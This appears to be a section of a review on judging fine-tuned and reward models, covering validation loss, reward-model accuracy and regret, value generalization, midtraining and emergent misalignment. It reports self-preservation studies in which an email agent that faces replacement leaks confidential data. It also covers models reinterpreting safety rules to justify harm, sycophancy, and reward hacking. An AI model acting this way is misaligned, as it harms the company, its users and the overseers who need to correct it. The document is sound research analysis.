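In a study of code generation, selecting checkpoints at the minimum validation loss worked well. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to programming problems. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, seeing its earlier attempts each time so that it would try something different. The goal was to raise coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes all the tests.

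On HumanEval+, a set of 164 problems, validation loss was lowest and coverage was highest after two epochs. Loss was 0.409, 0.389 and 0.444 after one, two and three epochs, and coverage was 95.7%, 96.3% and 95.5%. On a second benchmark, loss was lowest after one epoch. Coverage was 88.4% after both one and two epochs, then 87.2% after three.

These differences are small. On HumanEval+, the best and worst checkpoints differed by about one problem. On the other benchmark, the drop between epochs two and three was 1.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.4). Fithian and colleagues scored only the first three epochs, so we can't tell from their results whether coverage would have kept falling.

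Validation loss may also track coverage better than it tracks the quality of a single answer. An overconfident model repeatedly writes nearly the same solution, which lowers its coverage and raises its loss on other valid solutions. A judge who sees one answer per prompt wouldn't notice the repetition. The study didn't test this explanation.

Fithian and colleagues held out whole problems rather than individual solutions, because solutions to the same problem can be near-duplicates. Comparisons that share a prompt should also be held out together. Otherwise, memorized training responses can lower a model's validation loss.

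### Reward-model accuracy and the resulting responses

Researchers usually report a reward model's ranking accuracy, which doesn't depend on margin size, instead of its loss. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts regret, the quality a language model loses by optimizing a learned reward instead of the true one.

The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same comparisons, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers optimized one language model against the substitute and another against the standard. They then used the standard to score both models' improvement and divided the first model's improvement by the second's.

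More accurate substitutes led to better language models. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. But substitutes with similar accuracy could lead to very different results.

How closely accuracy tracked results depended heavily on the prompts used to measure it. With best-of-$n$, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for mathematics prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the relation for PPO, but mattered less for best-of-$n$.

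Testing on responses from the language model the researchers planned to optimize did not consistently help. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two helped only slightly, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-$n$ and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between a reward model's confidence and its actual accuracy. It barely correlated with the results for best-of-$n$ (0.17) or PPO (0.06). This supports ignoring a rise in validation loss that comes only from overconfidence. However, they ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the PPO result doesn't capture how overconfident scores can weaken that penalty in ordinary RLHF.

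In the earlier example of a score made up of true quality and independent normal noise, accuracy determines how much of an increase in reward is real. Wen and colleagues computed the relation numerically, but it also has a simple formula. If the reward model ranks a share $a$ of random pairs correctly, the share of the increase that is real is

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of the increase is real, at 75% half of it, and at 90% about nine tenths.

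Some experimental results were far from this curve. When the standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, optimization hardly ever reduced the true score. When the standard was a reward model trained with 15% of labels flipped, nearly every substitute eventually made the language model worse, which independent normal noise can't explain. The substitutes also differed only in randomly flipped labels. Real reward models can share systematic errors, such as a preference for longer responses, and accuracy may predict their effects less well.

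### How a small error can cause a large loss of quality

Even a very low error on test data does not guarantee good results after optimization. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that shows what is missing. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one and $\rho$ the distribution of the test responses. If optimization with KL penalty $\beta$ reaches its exact best solution, then

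$$\text{regret} \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\text{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

The variance measures the learned reward's error on the test responses, ignoring any constant added to every score. The coverage factor $C$ measures how different those responses are from the ones written by models optimized for $h$, $r$ or any mixture of the two. It is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any such model and its probability in the test data.

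The bound follows in two steps. Regret is at most $1/(2\beta)$ times the largest variance of the error under any of these optimized models. None of these models gives any response more than $C$ times its probability in the test data, so the error's variance under each model is at most $C$ times its variance on the test data.

Their main example resembles the one-in-a-thousand quirk that best-of-$n$ sampling finds so easily. Good responses have a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0. Bad responses have a true reward of −1, but the learned reward gives them 1. If 0.1% of the reference model's responses are bad, the average squared error is only 0.004. After optimization, the share of bad responses depends on the KL penalty:

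| KL penalty $\beta$ | Average squared error on the reference model's responses | Bad responses after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 96% |

The learned reward and its test error are the same in all three rows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the coverage factor is about 960 and the bound on regret is 19. The actual regret is about 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it correctly indicates that the small test error does not guarantee low regret.

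Collecting more labels on ordinary responses is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 different bad responses and each label corrects the score of only the response it belongs to. The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues then gives a 95% chance that, after 71,000 labels on the reference model's responses, at least 73% of the optimized model's responses will still be bad at $\beta = 0.1$. About 1,500 labels are enough to remove the problem with the same confidence if the labelled responses come from what they call the envelope distribution, which favours responses that the model might write after optimization, including unlikely ones. A real reward model generalizes from each label to similar responses, so the numbers would differ.

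*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for best-of-$n$ sampling. In the worst case, regret shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the reward model's error, so cutting the error to an eighth cuts the regret only to a quarter. The harm again comes from rare responses that appear when $n$ is large. The guarantee is better when the reference model gives enough probability to every response the ideal model would write.

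### Which tests predict the quality of the responses

How well a reward-model benchmark predicts results depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four. It tested 113 reward models on this benchmark, then had each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87.

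Malik and colleagues also found that training a reward model for more than one epoch can improve it. For eight of 18 combinations of base model and data, the best model had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in PPO. Developers who use a single epoch to prevent overfitting may therefore be giving up some accuracy, although Cohere's reward models collapsed in their second epoch.

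The benchmark was less useful for predicting PPO results. In a test with 17 reward models, it identified the poor ones, but those scoring from about 50 to 69 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the language model being trained, and others because they had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that reward model itself.

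High accuracy may also fail to help because accuracy ignores the distance between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow if a reward model gives almost the same score to all the responses a language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The same reward model's scores can vary widely on one language model's responses and little on another's, so no single ranking of reward models suits every language model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

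Razin and colleagues showed this by taking an accurate reward model and shrinking the differences between its scores without changing their order. They put the scores of all their reward models on a common scale, so the comparison didn't just reflect different units. The perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the language model's own responses correctly. In the first epochs, some of these imperfect rewards worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

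Another approach checks a reward model's reasons as well as its choices. Generative reward models write an explanation before they choose a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user's presentation has gone terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but its explanation cites the bulleted list as the reason.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models whose accuracy was within one percentage point on three benchmarks. A language model trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On one of the benchmarks, the second reward model gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first.

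The table shows how well each measure predicted the quality of language models after optimization. The figures are Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

| Study | Measure of the reward model | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | 0.87 | No single figure |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Not tested | −0.28 |
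| Razin and colleagues | Variance of the scores | Not tested | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy and variance combined | Not tested | 0.94 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Share of choices with both the right answer and a sound reason | Not tested | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The highest correlations come from small experiments. Razin and colleagues used only a handful of reward models, including the one they built to be accurate but slow, which helps explain why their correlation for accuracy is negative. Lai and colleagues also used only a few, and their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, which makes any relation with accuracy hard to see. They also trained two of the reward models to give sound reasons, using explanations from Gemini 3 Pro as the standard, and Gemini 3 Pro also judged the reasons in the test. The correlation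 of 0.87 in *RewardBench 2* is based on far more reward models.

Benchmarks for user-specific preferences have so far been less predictive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three of them. The best had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the other two never exceeded 0.15. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six reward models, and with so few models even the best result could easily be due to chance.

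The order of two reward models can also change during reinforcement learning. When it does, no ranking made before training can be right throughout. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one language model learned from a specially trained reward model and another from an off-the-shelf one, and a separate judge rated both language models. The first peaked at 803 points but had fallen to 502 by step 460, when the second was at its peak of 542. Between steps 320 and 460, the first model's score from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

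### Choosing settings and catching broken runs

In supervised fine-tuning, validation loss is a reasonable way to choose a learning rate or batch size when the model, dataset and training method are fixed. The choice among runs with nearly equal losses should depend on response quality. Held-out accuracy can serve a similar purpose for reward models, especially for best-of-$n$ sampling, if the test prompts resemble the ones developers will use the model on.

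Validation loss is also an easy way to catch broken runs. In O'Neill and colleagues' main set of experiments, 38 LoRA runs ended with a higher loss than the untrained model, all of them at the highest learning rate. When the researchers kept that rate constant, the final loss was 1.7 to 5.0 above its earlier minimum. A reward model whose validation loss stays near 0.693, like the ones OpenAI trained on 2,000 comparisons, has probably learned very little.

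DPO's validation loss can't be used to choose $\beta$, because the same model has a different loss at each value. Suppose a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and every log-ratio has moved up or down by 10 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margins are 1 and the loss is 0.563. At $\beta = 0.5$ the margins are 5 and the loss is 1.257. DPO and IPO losses aren't comparable either, because their formulas differ.

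Validation loss alone is also not enough to decide when to stop preference training or which model family to use. Developers need to judge responses from several checkpoints and test abilities that the training data don't cover, as IFEval did for the customer tasks.

A good validation result also doesn't show that the model has learned the right rule. If labellers always prefer the longer response, a model can match 100% of held-out labels just by measuring length.

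## From predicting comparisons to holding the intended values

Developers collect comparisons because they want a model to be honest or considerate in situations that no labeller has seen. Held-out comparisons only measure how well the model predicts more labels of the same kind. The argument that good prediction doesn't imply good values has three premises: many rules fit the same comparisons, held-out comparisons from the same source can't separate those rules, and the model's behaviour in other situations depends on which rule training favoured.

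If all three are true, a model can reach the best possible ranking accuracy without holding the intended values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses the social psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. By that definition, a model holds a value if it acts on that value even when another rule that fits the comparisons would lead to a different action.

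### Rules that ordinary comparisons can't separate

The first premise is hard to deny. Suppose a user gets the date of a battle wrong, and a labeller prefers the reply that politely corrects it. That preference fits the rule "tell the truth", but it also fits "be accurate about dates", "sound like an expert" and "write whatever this labeller would approve of". More comparisons rule out some of these rules, but only those that would pick a response the labeller rejected.

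Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into the same problem when they fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on example chats. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified, so they wrote examples of it doing so. The model learned to ask all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they fit "always ask" as well as they fit the intended rule.

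The second premise is strictly true only if two rules agree on every pair that the source produces, and nearly true if they rarely disagree. Suppose they differ on one pair in 1,000, and labellers follow the intended rule 75% of the time. A model with the wrong rule then loses only 0.05 percentage points of expected accuracy. With 2,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about one point, and the rules disagree on only about two of the pairs.

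Comparisons written to make the rules disagree are far more informative. In the running example with 1,000 correct labels, the better response is always longer and the length feature is twice as large as the quality feature, so the minimum-norm fit relies mainly on length. If the better response is instead shorter in just one comparison, the model could store this exception in that comparison's private feature. But shifting weight from length to quality fits the data with a smaller norm, and the new fit correctly ranks new pairs in which the shorter response is better. If the quality feature is only a tenth as large as the length feature, it takes 25 such comparisons to get this result. The second premise therefore fails for any rival rule that developers have thought of and can write comparisons against, but it still holds for rivals nobody has thought of.

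### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of opinions

Testing the third premise requires an experiment in which two models learn from identical data but start with different expectations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports one. A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed them to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for things associated with American culture.

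They then generated a set of documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

The two models generalized differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the chats never mentioned. The one trained on documents about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The researchers also trained control models on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese chats. These models showed the two values less strongly, so the chats seem to have strengthened them. The results are averages over four training runs.

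Li and colleagues also tested the method on a problem closer to safety. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases before the full training and 5% after it. Fine-tuning without the documents reduced the rate only to 48%.

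The reasons in the spec mattered too. When Li and colleagues used a spec with five bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed subrules cut it only to 12%.

The fine-tuning in these experiments used demonstrations, not comparisons. A demonstration has no rejected response, so training on it doesn't single out any response to make less likely, whereas DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. The cheese result shows that identical data can lead to different values, but not how strongly earlier training on text would influence a model trained with DPO.

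### How well the result holds up

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments. Their retests of the released models closely matched the original rates of harmful action:

| Model and added training | Original result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, none | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning only | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, documents and fine-tuning | 5% | 3% |
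| Qwen3-32B, none | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning only | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, documents and fine-tuning | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 but a small one to Qwen3, where fine-tuning alone produced most of the change. In the original experiments, Qwen3 could reach a rate near zero without the documents if it was fine-tuned on enough examples with written reasoning.

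The cheese result was less consistent. Documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese chats. To separate this from the effect the original experiment was meant to show, Baines and colleagues calculated an interaction. If $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value, the interaction is

$$T(\text{documents and chats}) - T(\text{chats only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

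The interaction is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the model also learns from the chats. Across six models and two values, it was clearly positive in six of 12 cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 0.16 for the pro-American value and −0.04 for affordability, which was not significantly different from zero. Three of the six models, when trained on the documents about America, were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Each result comes from a single training run, and not all of the original data and scoring code were available, so some of the inconsistency may be noise or differences in method.

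Baines and colleagues also built a cleaner test, set in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow one rule or the other. They then trained all the copies on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same crew.

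When the rules later conflicted, the model given text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model given text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This strongly supports the third premise. No held-out example of the original kind could have distinguished the two models.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The running example is similar, because the model's prior determines the outcome only where the data don't. A few examples can therefore be enough to correct a wrong rule if they are chosen deliberately, but also to undo a good rule if they are bad and share a pattern.

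In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the 2% of conflicting examples, although it behaved very differently in the task. The difference in behaviour grew as following the charter required a greater sacrifice, which fits Rokeach's idea that values show under challenge.

The agentic test gave a similar but milder result. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the same replacement gave a rate of 65%. The documents helped at every proportion of contradictory examples, but at 20% the rate returned to its starting level of 67%.

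Documents alone also did little to teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the charter raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%.

### Negative results and a partial replication

Two months before the cheese experiment, OpenAI reported a largely negative result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Researchers trained one copy of a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. A third copy got no such documents. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

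The models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The model trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour usually scored about the same on more realistic chat tests, though the latter did better on one of them. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI used texts such as plot summaries and news reports about AI systems facing a choice, while Li and colleagues used explanations of a spec. More importantly, OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no later training taught the model to act on what it had read. Li and colleagues had also found that documents produced far less than the full effect without matching fine-tuning. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it suggests that a good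 prior may not last through long training on other goals.

Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, without letting it reason first, the advantage from reading the charter shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

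Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, using documents and chats that illustrated a list of desirable traits. The company tested the model in situations unlike the chats, including long conversations with a simulated client suffering from delusions. Fine-tuning on the chats helped in all four safety tests, and midtraining helped in most. Getting the method to work took many weeks. Early models lost general abilities, and they could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them.

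The Gemini experiment supports the method as a practical tool, but it doesn't test the third premise, because the researchers didn't give models with different expectations the same ambiguous data. In a brief comparison with preference training, ordinary DPO mainly lowered the probability of rejected responses without making the good ones more likely. A bounded variant worked about as well as imitation but was harder to tune.

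### DPO on one value at a time

In an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues come closer to asking what models learn from comparisons. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models, such as not telling white lies, even to make someone feel better. For 49 of the values, they found enough pairs in public preference datasets to build a training set of 4,000 pairs for each. In every pair, one response clearly expressed the value better. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each of four base models on each value.

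To measure the side effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values recommend different actions. Let $a$ be how often the model acts on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ how often it does so afterwards. The transfer from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a \\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a model's rate rises from 60% to 70%, it has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so the transfer is 0.25. If the rate falls from 60% to 45%, the transfer is −0.25.

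Training models on a value consistently made them follow it more, which is encouraging for preference training. It also changed how they acted on other values, in ways that the wording of the values barely predicted. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05 between the transfer between two values and the similarity of their written descriptions.

They predicted transfer better by using the model's activations, its internal numerical states, from before training. For each value, they took the average difference between the activations on responses that supported the value and those on responses that opposed it. The similarity between two values' differences predicted transfer between them with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for such a method was 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while transfer can depend on which value is trained.

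This is useful but far from reliable, since a rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The cause of the transfer is also unclear, because pairs that differ in honesty may also differ in length or tone, and a model could learn those features instead. The activations came from separately generated responses, so quirks of the public datasets can't easily explain the whole correlation, but the generated responses may have had some of the same confounds.

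Still, the result matters for anyone who labels comparisons with one virtue in mind. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and much less accurate. These effects don't follow from the definition of warmth, and held-out comparisons about warmth wouldn't reveal them.

Some combinations of values may also be easier to hold than others. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into each conversation a reply that violated one of the values and checked whether the model returned to its training. Models recovered better when their values had similar activations (correlation 0.43). The similarity of the values' descriptions again predicted little.

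### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

A model can generalize a bad lesson beyond its training data, even though generalization is usually a good sign. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. GPT-4o then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

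In the experiment's control, the prompts asked for the same kind of insecure code for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. As with the cheese preferences, the model's behavior elsewhere depended on what the examples seemed to imply about the assistant.

One explanation, summarized in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. Insecure code without a warning is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code shifts the assistant towards that character. The shift affects every topic because the model uses the same character everywhere. A competing explanation is that fine-tuning happens to change parts of the network that also control unrelated behaviour.

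Nadaf's experiments favour the first explanation. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences in activations between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed the directions of these differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

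Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so the result doesn't prove that a model could learn the bad advice without the broad change. The control also failed in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on code, where models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

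In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a solution that fits narrow training data without making the model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equal or lower loss. This suggests that the broadly misaligned solution is easier to reach than a narrow one, although they varied little besides the schedule.

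A model's existing competence may also matter. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. This would make sense if a model has to recognize an answer as bad before it can infer anything about the assistant from it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent change in values was largely explained by differences in response length, a superficial feature of the data. With the lengths equalized, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

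### The effect of more training

If the broad solution takes time to develop, stopping early could prevent it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the open models became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

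In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In five of seven runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of the skill. Misalignment became detectable late in a single epoch of about 40 steps, so limiting training to one epoch would not have prevented it.

Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models more misaligned, on average after only 39% of the task. No model could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical harm is too similar to the general questions about harm for training to separate them. Their method can't detect small effects, so misalignment may begin somewhat earlier than they measured.

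Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that early stopping mostly reduces the spread by weakening the lesson itself. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data such as unsafe medical advice, varying the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and amount of data. They then related $p_{\text{in}}$, the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject, to $p_{\text{out}}$, the rate in another subject. The results for each pair of subjects lay close to one line:

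$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With illustrative values of $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time gives unsafe answers elsewhere 16% of the time. At 90% the figure is 41%, and at 99% it is 65%. The rise from 90% to 99% in the trained subject thus adds 24 points elsewhere. This may partly explain why Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear only when a task was nearly complete.

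Changing which layers were trained had more effect on the slope. For training on medical advice and testing on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. But sycophancy increased at almost the same rate in other subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers could change.

A safeguard can also fail when training runs for more epochs. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint on a model's internal features that prevented emergent misalignment during one epoch, but the misalignment returned when training continued for several epochs.

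These experiments all used demonstrations. They suggest that further training strengthens whatever broad rule the model has inferred, which is different from memorizing individual examples. Developers would not notice this from a validation set drawn from the trained subject, because the model may still be getting better at predicting that set.

### A helpful prior or an unchecked one

The evidence supports two readings of what happens when a model overfits its comparisons. In the optimistic reading, pre-training has already given the model a good understanding of honesty, care and similar values. The comparisons only need to indicate which of these the developers want, and memorizing some wrong labels does little harm. Three results fit this reading. Zephyr's chat scores improved, DPO on 4,000 pairs reliably strengthened the chosen value in four base models, and Gemini applied traits learned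 from short chats in long, adversarial conversations.

On the pessimistic reading, the model's dependence on its prior is the problem. The charter and profit models learned equally well from the same examples, and only tests outside those examples showed which rule each had learned. Developers will see the same good validation results whether pre-training favours a rule close to the intended one or a rule that merely coincides with it on their data. Hubinger's argument about inductive bias applies here too.

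The two readings agree that the prior does much of the work. They disagree about how often it leads to the wrong rule in situations that matter, and whether fitting the comparisons more closely makes that worse. The published experiments don't settle this for preference training, but a few changes to them could:

| Experiment | Expected result if the prior makes overfitting mostly harmless | Expected result if the prior is an unchecked risk |
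|---|---|---|
| Train different base models with DPO on the same ambiguous comparisons, then test them where the candidate rules disagree | Most follow the intended rule | They follow different rules despite similar ranking accuracy |
| Repeat the training for one, two, four and eight epochs | The chosen rule stays the same as validation loss rises | Longer training strengthens a wrong rule or replaces the right one |
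| Add 2% of wrong labels, either at random or all favouring one rival rule | Neither kind changes the rule much | The patterned errors change the rule and the random ones don't |
| Make the intended rule increasingly costly to follow | The model keeps following it | The model abandons it as the cost rises |

The first experiment should also include models midtrained on different documents, as in the charter study, along with copies trained on only the documents or only the comparisons. Without those controls, we couldn't tell whether a model's later opinions came straight from the documents. The tests should measure actions as well as stated values, since the charter models' conversations showed no sign of changed behaviour.

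Even these experiments cover only rival rules the researchers have thought of. In a harder version, one team would hide a rule in the comparisons, and a second team, not told the rule, would try to find it by examining the trained model. The second team's success rate would give some idea of how often developers might miss a wrong rule that nobody planted.
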